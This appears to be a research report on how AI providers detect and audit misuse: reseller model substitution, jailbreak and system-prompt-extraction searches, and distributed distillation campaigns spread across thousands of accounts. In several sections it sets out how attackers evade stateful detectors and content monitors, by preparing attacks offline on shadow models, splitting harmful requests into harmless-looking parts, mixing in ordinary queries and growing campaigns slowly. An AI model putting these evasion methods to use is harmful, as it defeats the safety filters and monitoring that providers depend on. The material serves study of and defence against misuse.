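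The test distinguished the two models in each of the four pairs using predictability alone. It also correctly found no difference between two halves of the same model's output. The researchers mixed texts from two models to imitate an update partway through data collection. The test detected a rise in the newer model's share from 1% to 5%, but missed a rise from zero to 1%.

Four of the five OpenAI models had been retired by January 2024, and some differed so much that they were easy to tell apart. A small change by a current provider may be harder to detect. The method also doesn't measure refusals unless the tester includes requests that a model might refuse, since a provider could tighten its safety filters without changing the hotel reviews.

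This kind of monitoring is affordable. The longest set of 22,000 texts came to about 6.2 million tokens, which would cost a little over $60 on Sonnet 5.5. A tester who only wants to know whether earlier findings still hold can spend less by resending some of the inputs that produced them.

### A reseller may not be serving the named model

A tester who buys access from a reseller can't be sure which model the target is. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers between September and December 2025. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models.

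The researchers also tested the check on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one. It wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model in 3% of decisions and missed a swap in 5%. A false-positive rate of 3% per decision would account for about one of the 11 failures.

The fingerprint is less reliable for identifying which model a reseller is serving. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet its accuracy on the AIME problems was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's. A model of 9 billion parameters is very unlikely to come that close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics, so the fingerprint may have detected a real difference but matched the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a substitute can keep up on standard tests.

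Passing the check didn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers, even though its score on medical exam questions fell by more than half and its answers to them agreed with the official ones only half the time. The researchers guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Cut-off inputs or wrong settings could have had a similar effect, and the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

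Safety results also differed. Under one attack, the official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A tester working through a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was. The error can also go the other way. Under a different attack, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official 0.02, although both scores are so small that the difference may mean little.

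One reseller was fairly faithful on science and mathematics, losing an average of 2.6 percentage points of accuracy against 6.5 and 9.8 for the others, but customers had no easy way to identify it. Price did not predict accuracy loss across the 24 endpoints, though a sample that small could miss such a relationship. Four of the 17 resellers identified shut down before the researchers finished the paper, so anyone who had used those four can no longer check what they were testing.

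### Comparing a local model with an API

When an API offers an open-weight model, the customer can run an authentic copy locally and compare it with the API. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one API response per prompt.

The test first has the local model answer each prompt 100 times. It then scores every answer, including the one from the API, using the local model's ranking of all possible next tokens, from most to least likely, at each point in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and less likely wording scores higher.

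Next, the test finds where the API's answer falls among the m local ones:

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers and ties with none, r is 0.37. If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local answers and is equally likely to have any rank among them. Over many prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API runs a different model, its answers will often be unusual for the local model, and the values may bunch up near one end.

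The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is. With the n values sorted from smallest to largest and r(i) as the i-th of them, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th value would lie if the values were spread perfectly evenly. For 100 prompts, ω² would be 0.0008 with a perfectly even spread and about 8.3 if the values were spread evenly over only the upper half of the range. When the models are identical, ω² exceeds about 0.46 in only 5% of tests, and Zhu and colleagues use that 5% level as their cut-off for declaring the models different.

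One test takes 100 queries to the API, which cost very little, and 10,000 local answers capped at 30 tokens each.

To find out what the test can detect, the researchers secretly had an altered version of a model answer some of the queries. They varied that share from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over the range. A perfect detector would score close to 1, while a test no better than chance would score 0.05, because it flags 5% of unchanged models.

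| Secret change | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Hidden jailbreaking instructions | 0.86–0.89 | 0.89–0.90 | not tested |

The test almost never detects compression to 8 bits, which may not matter much if the answers hardly change. The last row matters more for shadow models because it shows that a model with exactly the right weights can still be a poor stand-in for the deployed system. The weights were identical and the prompts were ordinary chatbot conversations, but when hidden instructions were used on most queries, they changed the answers enough for the test to detect them nearly every time.

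On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at the hosting company Nebius and 99% at Novita, another host. It flagged Gemma-2-9B at Nebius in 31% of trials and Mistral-7B at Hugging Face in 19%, which the researchers did not count as significant. When the authentic models ran on a different type of graphics processor, the test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials, so hardware alone may raise the flag rate slightly above the expected 5%.

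A flag doesn't show what caused it, and some causes are harmless. A rival test flagged the Mistral service in every trial because the API left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%.

The method needs an authentic local copy of the model, so it can't check whether a reseller is serving the real GPT-5, whose weights are not public. It also doesn't measure how good a shadow model is. It tests whether two models are identical, so it would almost certainly report a mismatch if the local reference were a distilled copy, even if that copy shared many of the target's weaknesses.

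For a closed target, a tester can only measure transfer by sending a sample of inputs to the real service. If 20 of 100 inputs that worked on the shadow model also work on the target, the transfer rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The tester also needs to send some inputs that failed on the shadow model to find weaknesses that only the target has.

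## How does a provider notice unusual querying from one account?

Every input a tester sends to the real service passes through the provider's controls. People tend to confuse the four kinds of control because any of them can lead to an error message or a closed account.

A rate limit slows an account down, whatever its queries contain, and reports nobody. Even a test with 25,000 inputs can stay within it.

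A volume alarm alerts the provider when an account sends far more traffic than usual, but doesn't block it. The provider can't tell from the count alone whether the cause is an attack or a successful product launch, and a small test never sets off the alarm.

A content filter scores one query at a time, sometimes together with the answer. It can stop an attacker's first query, even from a new account. But it keeps no record of earlier queries, so it scores the thousandth variation of a refused request as if it were the first.

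A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists its parts as a store of past queries, a similarity measure and a threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the provider can reject it or ban the account. An attacker who prepares an input offline and sends it once leaves no similar earlier queries for the detector to match it with.

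Providers can also combine these controls. For example, a provider can record how many of an account's queries the content filter flags, instead of treating each flag separately.

### The traces of a search and of a copy

A tester who searches for an attack directly on the target, with only black-box access, has to work by trial and error. After the target refuses the first version of the input, the tester changes a few words, sends the new version and keeps whichever version got the better answer. Most changes don't help, so after a few thousand rounds the provider's logs contain thousands of variations of one text, most of them followed by a refusal.

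Attacks on image classifiers also produce many similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons: each step of the search changes the picture only slightly, and to choose the next step, the attacker has to send a cluster of pictures that differ slightly from the current one.

Near-identical queries teach a copy of a model little, so someone making one does better to cover many topics, with questions that an ordinary customer could have asked and that the model has no reason to refuse. Any sign of copying is therefore in the account's queries as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that copying methods draw their queries from sources such as encyclopedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical topics, so the mix of subjects and phrasing differs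 from that of normal traffic.

A detector built for one of these traces can easily miss the other. Searching on an unmodified open-weight shadow model leaves neither trace with the provider, but collecting the target model's answers to train a distilled one may leave the trace of copying.

### Detectors for image classifiers

Researchers first built detectors for both traces on models that sort images into classes. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for copying. For each new image from a customer, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. With ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The copying methods of the time generated artificial images at fixed distances from earlier ones, which produced spikes in the curve. Once a customer has sent 100 images, the detector applies the Shapiro–Wilk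 test, a standard check of how closely numbers fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

On a model that read handwritten digits, PRADA detected two copying methods after 120 to 140 queries. It took 5,560 queries to detect a third, because the first 5,000 were random images. On a model that recognised traffic signs, PRADA missed one method unless the researchers made the test stricter. The stricter test raised false alarms in only 0.1% of 50-query chunks from most simulated customers, but it raised many for a self-driving car that sent photo after photo of the same approaching sign. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable in every deployment. They also found that attackers could avoid detection by adding three to ten extra queries for each original one.

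PRADA responds more to how these methods generated images than to the copying. *D-ADD* (2025) describes it as unsuitable for detecting methods that aim to reproduce a model's general function, including one that sends pictures from an unrelated collection.

Chen and colleagues introduced stateful detection to catch the queries a user makes while searching for an attack. Their detector stores each user's images and runs them through a neural network that gives similar pictures similar coordinates. It then averages the distance from a new image to the 50 closest earlier ones, and flags the query if the average is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

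Chen and colleagues tried two known attacks on a classifier of small photographs. Both always succeeded eventually. One needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, which is almost as often as the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier images and can start over after each detection. If the provider closed the account each time, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts for one success. They note that their method, by definition, can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline.

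*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the neural network with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from random samples of each image. Nearly identical images share many of these codes. Blacklight also compares queries from different accounts. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the slowest to be detected took fewer than 40 on average.

Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries in all but one type of attack. The detector of Chen and colleagues flagged under 2%, as expected from a design that fires once in 51 queries. When the provider rejected flagged queries but the attacker carried on, no attack succeeded against Blacklight, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the older detector. Li and colleagues did not try to detect attacks prepared on a substitute model, and they left text inputs to future work.

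Harmless queries can also be very similar to each other, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out, and a detector that compares single pairs will then raise false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) measured the problem by adding 2,000 stills from camera feeds to 5,000 other harmless images. With its default settings, Blacklight had an average false-positive rate of 31% on one image collection and 42% on another. After the researchers tuned Blacklight, the rate fell to zero, but the detector caught only 67% and 54% of attack queries.

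Their own detector adds a second step. When it finds a run of similar images, it checks whether the model's confidence in its answers follows a pattern over time. It usually does in an attack, because the attacker bases each query on earlier answers, whereas stills from a camera don't depend on the model's answers. On average, the detector caught practically all attack queries, with false-positive rates of 0% and 6%.

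The 6% false-positive rate is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define the term in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The first definition would mean 420 false alarms among the 7,000 harmless images. The second would mean far fewer, because the stream contained far fewer attack queries than harmless ones. In a separate test with a clearer result, the detector flagged none of 300 harmless sequences of 50 images each, including 100 sequences of camera stills.

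### Detectors for language models

Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack when the target is a language model. A company that applies one instruction to 10,000 documents sends near-identical queries, and providers offer a caching discount for such traffic. The second step that Lee and colleagues added might not help much, because a developer improving a prompt also bases each new version on the previous answer.

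To detect copying, Liu and colleagues therefore compare whole batches of queries, which they call traffic windows, and not individual ones. Their test converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 queries with the same number of past queries that the provider believes to be harmless. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

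If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each group and between them, the result is zero, and the two groups look alike. If the similarity between them is only 0.5, the result is 0.2. To set the threshold, the researchers compared harmless batches with each other and took the value that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded, so the provider doesn't need any examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tried the test on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, covering four copying methods. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught every window in which all, half or a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of those in which a tenth did, and 59% of those in which a twentieth did. PRADA, adapted to text with as few design changes as possible, did no better than chance, flagging 51.6% of harmless users and 49% of attackers.

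The size of the window matters most when attack queries are rare. In a test on five of the pairings, detection with windows of 100 queries caught 1.2% of cases when 5% of the queries were attacks, and 4.8% when 10% were. With windows of 1,500 queries, it caught 74.4% and 93.6%. But a small copying job can finish before a provider has seen 1,500 queries, as Tramèr and colleagues copied their digit-recognition model with 650.

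In one of the hardest cases, attackers lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% by choosing queries that looked more ordinary. But this also lowered the accuracy of their copies from 76% to 67%.

The test depends heavily on the past queries being harmless. When attack queries made up 5% of them, the test wrongly flagged 62.7% of harmless windows, and at 10% it flagged 93.9%. A provider that has overlooked a copying campaign for months could end up with a detector that flags nearly all harmless querying.

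The 0.3% also comes from favourable conditions, because in each pairing the harmless windows came from the same public dataset as the past queries. A real provider has customers who translate recipes, check contracts or write code, and a new customer's unusual but legitimate queries may differ from past traffic as much as an attacker's do. Because the test measures difference rather than intent, it could flag that customer too. Liu and colleagues did not try it on production traffic.

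*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attackers searching for a query that makes a model reveal its hidden system prompt. AdvGuard first runs a content filter on each query. It then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request builds up a growing cluster of linked queries. AdvGuard passes clusters with unusually high total similarity to a small neural network, which uses the pattern of links to classify each one as an attack or a long conversation about one subject.

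In tests that mixed queries from four attack methods into five sets of harmless ones, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, usually less than 1%. Keeping a history helped most against LeakAgent, an automated attack. PromptGuard, a filter that judges queries one at a time, caught about 35% of LeakAgent's queries, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. On conversations from three public collections, where follow-up questions resemble earlier ones, AdvGuard caught every attack query and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless ones.

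Some of these figures are inconsistent. With the mix Nayan and colleagues describe, one attack query to nine harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would make nearly a quarter of all flags wrong. Yet the combined score they report for one such case implies that fewer than one in twenty were wrong. The ranking of the detectors is probably sound, but the exact rates are less reliable.

The test also made offline preparation look easier to detect than it is. When an attack method used a shadow model to generate candidates, the researchers sent all of them to the protected target. A real attacker would more likely send only the best few, leaving AdvGuard with little query history. AdvGuard would then rely mostly on its content filter, which alone caught 69% of attack queries in another of the researchers' tests.

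An attacker can avoid both repetition and obviously harmful wording by splitting a harmful task into questions that look harmless, asking them separately and combining the answers. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector can recognise this. They used a model to split two sets of questions into smaller ones. Well-protected models refuse the questions in one set and answer those in the other. The detector had to identify which set each smaller question came from.

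The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful query a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open-weight content filter, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

They then tried judging users instead of queries. For each user, the provider keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious queries, however long ago the user sent them, and a language model reads these together. They tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries. Judging users raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained filter, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger model. When attackers mixed in many harmless queries, false alarms rose considerably with every model.

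An AUC of 0.86 means that the method ranks a harmful user above a harmless one 86% of the time, not that it catches 86% of attackers. The test was harder than ordinary monitoring in one respect, because its "harmless" questions came from a collection made to test for dangerous knowledge and so were closer in subject to the harmful ones than most customers' questions would be.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

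Even a very good detector mostly flags innocent customers if attackers are rare. Suppose that a provider has one million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. A detector catches all 100 and has a false-positive rate of 1% per account. It therefore also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, or 9,999. The share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers is

100 / (100 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The provider has about 10,100 flagged accounts and can't tell from the flag alone which 100 belong to attackers. The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a given account belongs to an attacker from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That is enough to justify reviewing the account, but not banning it. The false-positive rate would have to be 0.01% for half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers.

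A second detector with the same 1% rate would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. But two detectors that both respond to repetitive text tend to flag the same harmless customers.

The published false-positive rates are also hard to compare with the 1% in this example, because few of them are per account. The table below converts four of them into the chance that a harmless customer sets off at least one false alarm in 6,000 queries, assuming that false alarms occur independently:

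| Detector | Published false-positive rate | Chance of a false alarm in 6,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful detection, 2019 (images) | 0.1% of queries | 99.8% |
| PRADA, medium threshold (traffic signs) | 0.6% of 50-query chunks | 51% |
| Traffic-window test (text) | 0.3% of 1,500-query windows | 1.2% |
| AdvGuard, highest rate (text) | 3.4% of queries | almost 100% |

Real false alarms are not independent, because they concentrate on certain kinds of customer, such as the self-driving car. Fewer customers would be flagged than the table suggests, but those customers would be flagged repeatedly. Still, a provider that closed an account at the first flag from a per-query detector would soon lose most of its heavy users. It has to wait until flags accumulate, which also gives attackers time.

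The traffic-window test does best in this comparison because it makes only four decisions for 6,000 queries. Even so, it would wrongly flag about 12,000 harmless accounts if every harmless account in the example sent 6,000 queries.

### What providers disclose

Providers publish the most detail about rate limits, because customers need the numbers to plan their work. Anthropic has also published test results for its content filters.

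Providers also report some of the misuse they find. Brown and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues about people who used language models at every stage of fraudulent job applications. A request to draft a cover letter is harmless by itself, so the provider had to consider many queries together to recognise the scheme.

Reports of this kind are evidence that providers investigate patterns of use, not just single queries. But they cover only cases that a provider caught and chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how many attackers it missed or how many innocent customers it investigated.

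Providers generally don't disclose how much traffic sets off a volume alarm or how many flagged queries lead to a review or a ban. They have good reason, since an attacker who knew these thresholds could stay just below them. Chen and colleagues suggest banning an attacker only after a random number of further queries, to hide which query led to the detection. The secrecy also means that an honest tester on an ordinary account can't work out in advance how many flagged queries would lead to a ban.

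## Can a provider detect querying that is spread over many accounts?

Providers apply thresholds for reviews and bans to each account separately, so an operator with thousands of accounts can keep each one below them. Providers have still caught several coordinated campaigns. They traced the best-documented ones through payment methods, network addresses and other clues outside the text of the queries. If an operator hides these clues, the provider has much less evidence.

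### The campaigns that providers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they obtained more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. Under the rate limits described earlier, an ordinary customer could send that many short queries in less than a minute, so an alarm based on the volume of queries from each account would have been unlikely to detect the collection.

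Anthropic identified the companies by matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior employees. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

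The wording of the queries helped too. One example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. It looks suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and its post contains no response from any of them.

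Eleven days before that post, Google Threat Intelligence Group had published its own report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* describes one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The prompts targeted reasoning in languages other than English, and Google's systems countered them automatically, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This campaign was small by comparison. Under Anthropic's limits, one new account could send 100,000 queries with short answers in under an hour, so an operator would not need many accounts for a campaign of this size.

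On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. An earlier White House memo, which Lawfare quotes, mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

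"Millions of requests" may be an understatement. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported about 190 million exchanges with Claude alone, from five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
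| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. It may have used so many accounts because of spending caps rather than per-minute limits, which allow far more exchanges than that. A Start customer may spend $500 a month, which buys about 12,000 queries with 2,000-token answers at the current price of Opus 5.5, so 50 million exchanges a month would take about 4,200 such customers. This estimate is rough because the campaign targeted older models, and Anthropic reports that resellers often pay with stolen cards or use stolen credentials.

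Operators also need spare accounts to replace those that providers ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some of the banned accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies buy access from the same resellers. One reseller network in the February cases ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Several operators can share an account in such a network, so the provider can't judge an operator by the account.

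In a ten-day operation, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account sent about six requests a day, written by real people who wanted the answers. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought some of its exchanges from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't have to query Claude for those.

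All of these campaigns aimed to copy a model's capabilities for use in a rival product. Anthropic describes no distillation case in which a company used the copy as a shadow model to prepare attacks on Claude. One lab instead tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude itself to learn which would get past the protections on its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

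The cases are still relevant to shadow models, because anyone distilling one has to collect answers in much the same way, though they may need far fewer. Gudibande and colleagues got most of the way to ChatGPT's score on one narrow task with 6,000 examples, which is less than the amount by which the figures above are rounded.

### What the queries alone reveal

Even if an operator hides the payment and network links between accounts, the provider can still see every account's queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much a provider can learn from these queries. This study and a later one on timing are both preprints by a single independent researcher, who also designed the simulated campaigns that the monitors had to find.

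The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that contains consumer chat but no API traffic. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses, and Khilar treated each address as an account. The development data covered about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar then froze the monitor and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data not used in its design.

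Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts, which Khilar calls colluders. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. Their volumes matched those of ordinary accounts, so no colluder stood out by sending too many queries.

The monitor converts each query into numbers that represent its meaning and combines each account's numbers into a topic profile. It compares the profiles with the previous four weeks of traffic, so that a topic everybody asks about doesn't count as unusual. Then it looks for a group of accounts whose profiles differ from normal in the same direction. It scores the most suspicious group and raises an alarm if that score is higher than nearly all the top scores from past weeks.

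There is always a most suspicious group, even in a week without a campaign. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. The monitor therefore detects a campaign only if

campaign's score > B

where B is the score that the most coordinated group of ordinary users stays below in, say, 99% of weeks. Khilar calls B the benign-coordination barrier. It depends entirely on the ordinary customers, so the same campaign could be obvious at one provider and invisible at another.

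A short argument shows what happens if some ordinary users behave exactly like the campaign. Let π be the share of weeks in which such a group appears, and let q be the chance that the monitor raises an alarm when it sees the group. The monitor then raises false alarms in at least π × q of all weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it follows that

q ≤ α / π

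The campaign looks the same as the group, so q is also the chance of catching the campaign. If α is 1% and such a group appears in 20% of weeks, any monitor will catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

When the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can add up evidence over several weeks. The average number of weeks it needs is about

ln(1/α) / D

where D measures how differently the weekly scores behave with and without the campaign. For a 1% false-alarm rate over the whole period of watching, this is 4.6/D. A disguise that halves D doubles the wait, but doesn't make the campaign undetectable unless D falls to zero.

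The amount a campaign can learn in secret is also limited. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries were maths questions of the kind the simulated campaigns targeted. A campaign of ordinary size could therefore ask about 290 of them over twelve weeks without exceeding that proportion. If the provider had an ideal monitor and knew which accounts to watch, the campaign could ask only about 51 more undetected. This extra number grows with the square root of the campaign's total queries, so quadrupling the total only doubles it. Real providers don't know which accounts to watch, which is most of the difficulty in detecting a campaign.

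### How well the content monitor worked

In the 17 unseen weeks, three versions of the monitor caught 86%, 97% and 100% of undisguised maths campaigns. They raised false alarms in about 2% of weekly samples without a campaign, roughly twice the rate Khilar had set. Detectors that judge one account at a time caught at most 1% of such campaigns in the development weeks.

Liu and colleagues' traffic-window test rarely raised false alarms in their own favourable conditions, but it did worse on real weekly traffic. Khilar set it to raise false alarms in 1% of weekly samples, and the actual rate was 11.6%. The test caught 60% of the maths campaigns. It measures any difference from past traffic, so it also detects ordinary changes from week to week.

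Detection rates depended on the subject of the campaign. In the development weeks, one version caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that covered a broad range of subjects and 1% of those that used random queries from real users. In the unseen weeks, mixing ordinary queries into a maths campaign completely defeated two of the three versions. The most robust version still caught between half and nearly all such campaigns, depending on the test.

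The monitor also can't distinguish copying from other unusual activity. GSM8K is a public set of school-level maths word problems used to test models. When harmless groups of 3 or 10 accounts worked through it in the development weeks, the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for a real copying campaign. In the unseen weeks, the same version raised an alarm in 87% to 88%. A research team that splits a benchmark run between colleagues' accounts would look like a coordinated campaign, and so might an honest tester who splits 25,000 candidate inputs on one subject between accounts.

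An alarm still gives the provider a useful lead, because in the development weeks 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the campaign. But the group contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so the provider would have to find the rest another way.

The largest obstacle is that colluders would be a very small share of a large provider's accounts. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each sample, but 50 colluders among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no version caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low. For a provider with a million active accounts, 2.5% is 25,000 accounts. All the accounts in the February disclosure total slightly fewer than that, and Alibaba's 3,500 would be 0.35%.

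Dividing the customers into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem. If a provider split a million accounts into groups of 300 and checked one sample from each group every week, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 67 false alarms a week. A campaign of 50 accounts would also mostly have only one account in any group it touched. Khilar tried 352 cases with one colluder per group, and every detector failed.

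As the number of accounts grew, the monitor stopped finding the colluders by itself, but the true set of colluders always scored above the alarm threshold when Khilar tested it directly, in samples of up to 10,000 accounts. Given 30% of the colluding accounts, the monitor could recover 96% to 100% of the whole campaign by looking for accounts with similar profiles, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

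Because the monitor learns what is normal from past traffic, a campaign that grows slowly can become part of that baseline, much as the contaminated history did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Such a campaign cut the most robust version's detection rate from 98% to 32%. The monitor may also find no difference in content if a company forwards its real customers' requests, as Moonshot did, though Khilar did not simulate that case.

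The most robust version raised no false alarms in 960 development samples, but those samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week resemble each other, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and reports that 74 of them failed, which suggests that this kind of traffic is hard to predict.

### What a hidden campaign is worth

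Escaping the monitor achieves little if the answers a campaign collects are useless. To measure how useful the answers would be, Khilar trained small student models on those each campaign would have collected and tested the models on GSM8K.

One student model, with 360 million parameters, solved 3.5% of the problems before training. After 3,000 queries from an undisguised maths campaign, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that evaded every detector raised the score by 4.4 points, 42% of that gain. A partly disguised campaign, which the most robust monitor caught about half the time, raised it by 7.6 points.

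These numbers suggest that hiding the querying is expensive, but they come from one very small student, one benchmark and two training runs. The 4.4-point gain is about 18 of 400 problems. The answers also came from existing datasets and recorded conversations, so no live model was queried.

A more serious doubt is whether the penalty for disguising queries applies to a shadow model. Another student, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5, could already solve such problems and mainly had to learn the expected answer format. It gained 9.8 points from the first 100 maths queries and nothing more from the next 800, and disguised queries worked just as well. Someone building a shadow model today would normally start from a capable open-weight model, so disguising their queries might hinder them very little.

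Catching a campaign in its first week can also be too late. By the first weekly alarm, the undisguised campaign had sent enough queries to raise the 360-million-parameter student's score by 8.8 points, most of the gain the student got from 3,000 queries.

### Why accounts that share a program take turns

The content monitor identifies only some of a campaign's accounts, so the provider needs a way to use those to find the others. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to do this using the times when each query arrived and when its answer finished, both of which a provider can record.

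The software behind a campaign usually runs several workers in parallel, each of which waits for a full answer before sending its next query. A dispatcher chooses the account for each query. With eight workers and 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at any moment. When a worker stops using one account, it soon starts using another, so the number of busy accounts hardly changes, whereas among 40 unrelated customers it would rise and fall by chance.

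Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = variance of the total number of queries in progress / sum of the variances for the separate accounts

If one worker switches back and forth between two accounts without a pause, each account is busy half the time and has a variance of 0.25. But the total is always exactly one, so its variance is zero and R = 0. For unrelated customers, R is about 1. If several workers choose among M accounts at random and each spends a share p of its time waiting for answers,

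R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With 40 accounts and workers that are busy 80% of the time, R is about 0.2. R doesn't depend on what the queries are about, so disguising their content doesn't change it.

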